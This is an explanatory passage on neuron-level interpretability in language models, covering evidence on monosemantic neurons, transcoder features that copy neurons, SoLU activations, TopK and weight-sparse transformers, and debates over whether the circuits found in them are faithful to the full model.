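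They ranked neurons by their estimated contribution to the model's preference for the correct verb, then kept the highest-ranked neurons and fixed all the others at their average activations. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the preference, and ablating those 200 instead removed almost all of it. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse partly because they used the outputs of the MLP layers, which have no privileged basis. Using neuron activations made the sets of neurons needed about 100 times smaller.

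Arora and colleagues also gave the instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, for example from Austin to Texas. An automatically generated description of this neuron refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, which fits its role.

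Other neurons have descriptions that fit less well. One neuron that helps the model answer "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'". It promotes a city name in the question about Dallas, but in other text it seems to respond to a pattern of spelling or sound. The team found 257 important neurons for this question and manually selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, so the account of the model's reasoning covers only a small part of them.

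These experiments test a neuron only on inputs from one task, so they can show that it is causally important for that task but not that it is monosemantic. Suppose a neuron tracks both plural subjects and chemical formulas. The sentences about athletes and managers contain no chemical formulas, so the neuron would look just as useful as one that tracks only plural subjects. Several polysemantic neurons can also produce a precise result together, as the three neurons for "social security" do. The French neuron in Pythia 6.9B may be monosemantic even though ablating it has very little effect. Arora and colleagues' main claim is only that sets of neurons can be as small and as faithful to the model as sets of sparse-autoencoder features.

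### Learned features that copy neurons

Some learned features are close copies of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 publicly available transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Each transcoder feature has one direction that it detects in the layer's input and another that it adds to the output. They counted a feature as a copy if both directions matched those of the same neuron with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. The table shows the results at the 0.6 threshold for one layer about two thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model.

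| Model | Share of features that copy a neuron | Share of all feature activations that come from copies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Copies are a minority of the features but are active much more often than the others. Their share grows with model size at least partly because larger models have more neurons to copy, while the transcoders stay the same size. Averaged over the second half of each model's layers, copies make up 14% to 59% of active features at the stricter threshold, and more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. These results are compatible with those for Claude 3 Sonnet, where most features also don't match a neuron.

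A neuron with a copy isn't necessarily monosemantic. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical copy is active only about a third as often as its neuron, so it may leave out the neuron's other meanings. A copy can also respond to several meanings, just as its neuron does. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in this layer activate. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to similar-sounding words like "red" and "ted". One transcoder's copy of the first neuron also responds to both "red" and "transparent". In a different transcoder, Shabalin and Piotrowski found features that respond only to "red" and roughly correspond to weighted combinations of several neurons.

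They tested monosemanticity more directly by showing a language model judge ten excerpts that activate one neuron and ten that activate another, then asking which of the two neurons a new excerpt activated. When the excerpts came from the neurons' strongest activations, the judge was about as accurate for neurons as for transcoder features. When they came from the full range of activations, its accuracy fell noticeably more for neurons than for features. This suggests that many neurons have a clear meaning at high activations but not at lower ones.

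The test is lenient in two ways. The judge only has to tell two neurons apart, which it can sometimes do even if both are polysemantic. Neurons in these models can also have large negative activations, and Shabalin and Piotrowski treated positive and negative activations as separate features. A neuron with one meaning when positive and another when negative could therefore score well on both features, even though the neuron as a whole is polysemantic.

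In another test, the researchers divided the strong activations of each of 50 random neurons into 16 clusters. A language model could distinguish between two clusters from the same neuron 93% of the time. Many of these neurons are probably polysemantic, but the test can't distinguish them from multifaceted ones, whose clusters could be just as easy to tell apart.

The clearest evidence against monosemantic neurons again came from word pairs. For each of 1,500 common pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the best single neuron in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B and looked at the text that activated it most strongly. None of these texts contained the pair, compared with 75.6% for the best transcoder features. But probes using eight neurons from one layer ranked a real example above a negative one 98% to 99% of the time. The neurons therefore carry the information together, as they did for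 "social security", and none is dedicated to a pair.

The result was different in Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many groups of neurons for each token. Each layer has about 92,000 neurons, compared with about 10,000 in Gemma 3 4B. For 20.1% of the best neurons in these groups, the strongest example contained the pair. This fits the superposition account, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two models differ in other ways.

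## Training networks to have more monosemantic neurons

Researchers can try to train a network to have more monosemantic neurons, instead of searching for them in a finished network. If superposition is the main reason neurons are polysemantic, this training should hurt performance, because a layer that uses a separate neuron for each feature can represent fewer features.

### An activation function that makes neurons compete

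Elhage and colleagues tried this in *Softmax Linear Units* by changing the nonlinear function in a transformer's MLP layers. The usual function, GELU, multiplies each value x by roughly sigmoid(1.7x), a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on x. Their replacement, SoLU, uses a multiplier that depends on every neuron in the layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax raises e to the power of each value and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The multipliers therefore add up to 1, and the largest values get most of the total.

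| Input | Multipliers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

In the first row, the two large values almost eliminate the two small ones. The other two inputs each add up to 4, but the one concentrated on a single neuron keeps 95% of its size, while the one spread over four neurons keeps only 25%. This difference favors aligning features with neurons during training.

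SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but SoLU models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and this gap grew with model size. Adding a LayerNorm, a standard rescaling step, after SoLU removed the gap. With it, models of up to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters) performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. Scores on standard tests were similar overall, though SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia.

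Such tests can miss differences inside the models. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) joined part of one model to part of another through a trained linear map. Feeding SoLU layers into a GELU model raised the loss more than feeding GELU layers into a SoLU model, which suggests that the two kinds of layer differ in what they can express.

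### How LayerNorm brings suppressed features back

LayerNorm subtracts the average of a list from each entry and divides by the standard deviation. Multiplying the whole list by a positive number multiplies the standard deviation by the same number, so the result doesn't change. The sum that softmax divides by is the same for every neuron, so it cancels:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · eˣ)

For example, SoLU shrinks (1, 1, 0, 0) to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), but LayerNorm turns both lists into (1, 1, −1, −1). Later layers therefore receive the spread-out pattern as if SoLU had never shrunk it.

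The factor eˣ remains, and it still favours large values over small ones in the same list. SoLU turns (4, 1, 1, 0) into about (3.6, 0.04, 0.04, 0), and LayerNorm can't restore the two middle values to their original size relative to the first. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested that these models have two tiers of features. Features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present, and features spread across several neurons have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active.

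To check whether LayerNorm restores features that SoLU had suppressed, the researchers compared activations before and after LayerNorm. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blind, but the result is what one would expect if LayerNorm restores suppressed features.

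The team also saw the drop and recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition. The evidence is not conclusive, because they had originally added LayerNorm to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, which may explain some of the recovery.

### A blinded comparison of 660 neurons

To measure interpretability, Elhage and colleagues took 60 random neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes. They added 60 from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU, for a total of 660. The evaluators, who were on the team, didn't know which model each neuron came from. They spent one to two minutes on each neuron, usually reading about 20 snippets of text that activated it strongly, and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

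In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. At 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons evaluated per model, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The team suggested that neurons in the largest model might track more sophisticated concepts that take longer to recognise, or that SoLU might work less well in deep models. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU scored about halfway between the baseline and the SoLU model of the same depth, so SoLU accounts for only part of the improvement.

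The SoLU models made it easier to find interpretable neurons, particularly in early layers, where the team had made almost no progress before. Three early-layer neurons each respond to the word "die" in a different language (German, Dutch or Afrikaans). A middle-layer neuron responds to numbers only when they count people. Some late-layer neurons help spell out words. For example, one activates on "st" and makes "rag" more likely next, as in "stragglers". The team also saw neurons split as models grew. A small model might have one neuron for hexadecimal text, while a larger one has separate neurons for individual hexadecimal characters.

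However, the experiment is little evidence of whether the neurons are monosemantic. The evaluators saw activations from before LayerNorm, which are not the values that later layers receive. They also saw mainly strong activations, which can hide a neuron's other meanings in any network, but especially in one that uses SoLU, because SoLU pushes competing features into weak activations. Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure, and that it was probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic models.

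### Why sparse activations are not enough

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, which relies on combinations of neurons, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

They explained this with a small example. Suppose a text always has exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is followed by its own token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, so it can make only two different predictions. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct token.

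- **The neuron is on for A only.** When A is present, the model predicts the right token with certainty and the loss is 0. The rest of the time, it gives each of the other three tokens a probability of 1/3, and the loss is ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
- **The neuron is on for A and B.** Whether it is on or off, two tokens remain equally likely, so the loss is always ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

A polysemantic neuron that is on half the time narrows down the next token more, on average, than a monosemantic neuron that is on a quarter of the time, so training favours the polysemantic one.

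The same reasoning applies to larger layers. Suppose a layer has ten neurons and exactly one of 100 equally likely features is on at a time. Assigning ten features to each neuron gives a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Giving nine features their own neurons and assigning the other 91 to the tenth neuron gives a loss of 0.91 × ln 91 ≈ 4.1.

The argument assumes there are more features than neurons. With enough neurons, each feature could have its own and the loss would be zero. The argument also depends on how common the features are. If A is present half the time and the others a sixth of the time each, a neuron for A alone gives a loss of about 0.55, while the best neuron for two features gives about 0.61, so a common enough feature can still get its own neuron. Real neurons have more than two activation levels, but this doesn't make them monosemantic, because a neuron could use different levels for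 different features.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture can't make a language model fully monosemantic, and turned to sparse autoencoders instead. Their argument doesn't rule out using such changes to increase the share of monosemantic neurons, which is all SoLU was meant to do.

### Toy models with a different loss

The preference for polysemantic neurons depends on the loss function. Suppose the model in the four-feature example instead minimises squared error, the sum of the squared differences between its predicted probabilities and the correct ones. Either neuron then gives a loss of exactly 0.5. If errors on A count for more than errors on the other features, the neuron that represents only A is better.

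Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks to minimize squared error and found that neurons can be monosemantic without increasing this error. They randomly compressed 512 features, about eight of which were present at a time, into 64 numbers and trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover the features. They then presented each feature separately and counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

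Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 508 of the 512 features had at least one such neuron. These neurons had negative biases, which filter out interference from other features by keeping a neuron inactive unless its input is strong enough.

Jermyn and colleagues then started every bias at about −1. At first no neuron activated, so the network couldn't learn, but a small penalty on the biases gradually moved them towards zero until neurons began to activate. The team removed the penalty for the second half of training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate and had a slightly lower loss. However, even very monosemantic networks kept roughly 64 highly polysemantic neurons. In a harder task that involved computing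 absolute values, more monosemantic networks also had a lower loss, but negative starting biases didn't reliably produce such networks without other adjustments.

Besides using a different loss function from language models, the toy networks had twice as many neurons as features, whereas language models probably have far more features than neurons. Adding neurons made the toy networks more monosemantic but increased the compute needed to run them, and simple attempts to reduce that compute by making the networks sparse raised the loss substantially.

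### Keeping only the largest activations

Later researchers have nevertheless returned to sparse activations. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained transformers that keep only the 64 largest of the 1,024 or 2,048 values in each layer's output and set the rest to zero. They phased in this restriction over the first fifth of training and left the last two layers unrestricted. Although these output coordinates are not MLP neurons, selecting the largest ones gives them a privileged basis too.

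The team used entropy to measure how widely each coordinate's average activation is spread over the vocabulary. In the sparse layers, entropy was between 6 and 7, equivalent to an even spread over about 400 to 1,100 tokens. In the early layers of an ordinary model, it reached 9.5, equivalent to about 13,000 tokens. Low entropy shows that a coordinate is selective, but a coordinate that responds to two unrelated words would also have low entropy.

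A second measure was meant to capture whether the tokens that activate a coordinate are related in meaning. It is based on how much the similarities between pairs of those tokens vary. The sparse layers scored lower on this too, which the team interpreted as greater coherence, but a set of equally unrelated tokens could also score low.

The team also increased individual coordinates while the model wrote a story. Increasing one they had labelled "work" produced a passage about a power plant and its engines, and increasing one labelled "number" produced a nearly meaningless string of number words. This shows that the coordinates affect the output roughly as expected, but each could still have more than one meaning.

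The restriction made the models noticeably worse. With 24 layers and 1,024 coordinates, perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) rose from 11.8 to 15.0. Doubling the number of coordinates lowered it to 11.6, so the restriction raised perplexity about as much as halving the width of the layer outputs. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions where guessing would give about 25%, accuracy fell from 56% to 31% in the narrower model and from 64% to 33% in the wider one, though Takahashi and colleagues describe accuracy on tests other than perplexity as largely on par with the ordinary models.

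*Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies the same kind of restriction to the MLP neurons themselves. Its main model scored 0.866 on an automated measure of interpretability, and the paper describes the neurons as highly monosemantic. It also reports that moderately wider layers can make up for the performance lost to extreme sparsity. These results don't contradict Bricken and colleagues, who argued only against fully monosemantic language models. A neuron can also score highly on the automated measure despite having a rare second meaning.

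### Setting most of the weights to zero

*Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that the LayerNorm problem is a reason to constrain the whole network, since a network can get around a constraint on one part of it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step and setting the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each location to be nonzero.

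In a weight-sparse model, each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many neurons uses more of the limited nonzero weights, which creates pressure during training to represent the concept in one neuron.

The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of neurons and other components, with the connections between them) that could do the task when they fixed everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training data.

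The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron activates for either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head, which moves information between tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Across the full range of training data, some but not all of the circuit's components were exactly monosemantic. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several components that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggested that a little superposition may always be useful, or that much wider models might remove it.

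These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team doesn't expect them ever to match the most capable models. The team also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team calls the extra computation a "terrible cost", accepted because this kind of training guarantees that the model has few connections. As a possible way to avoid the extra computation, the team trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark feature in a sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark.

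### Do the circuits show what the model does?

A small circuit that performs a task may not work the way the full model does. Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar two-layer models on simple stories. Drori mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, but found several signs that the circuits were misleading:

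- **A nonsense task.** The search found a circuit of about 30 components that completed sentences with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about ten.
- **Changed roles.** One component distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.
- **Missing steps.** In the full model, an attention head picked out the name in the sentence. In one circuit, it attended equally to every word.
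- **Different behaviour on new inputs.** In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the model should choose the pronoun that matches the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, where choosing the opposite of the second name's gender also works. Many of the circuits used that shortcut and failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time.

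LayerNorm may again be part of the problem. Removing most components shrinks the activations, and LayerNorm then scales up what remains, so a few components can have a much larger effect than in the full model. Preventing this rescaling made the circuits much larger, but improved their behaviour on new inputs in only one of two models.

These results don't transfer directly to the OpenAI circuits. Drori set removed components to zero instead of to their averages, because this gave smaller circuits, but later wrote that using averages might have been more faithful. One commenter replied that zeroing had generally given larger circuits in their own experiments. Another proposed a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which of the discarded components to remove to make the circuit fail.

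Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that fixing components at their averages is an imperfect test, but they had other evidence. Removing only the circuit's components severely damaged performance, and the team used one circuit to predict new mistakes. That circuit tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging over all the preceding text, so the team expected very long lists to cause mistakes, and they did, even with nothing removed from the model. Drori's objection is to the method of finding circuits, not to training with sparse weights.

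Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a simple rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. On new text, rules passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model. The figure was 9.6% in one of Drori's sparse models and 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same architecture and training data.

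Most of the nonzero weights therefore still have no reliable explanation, though the rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so they would miss more abstract patterns. A neuron with interpretable weights also isn't necessarily monosemantic. One neuron in the OpenAI model activates mainly on numbers, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found separate rules for its nine input weights, including ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. These rules describe parts of one broader feature, but each input weight of a polysemantic neuron could also have a clear rule.
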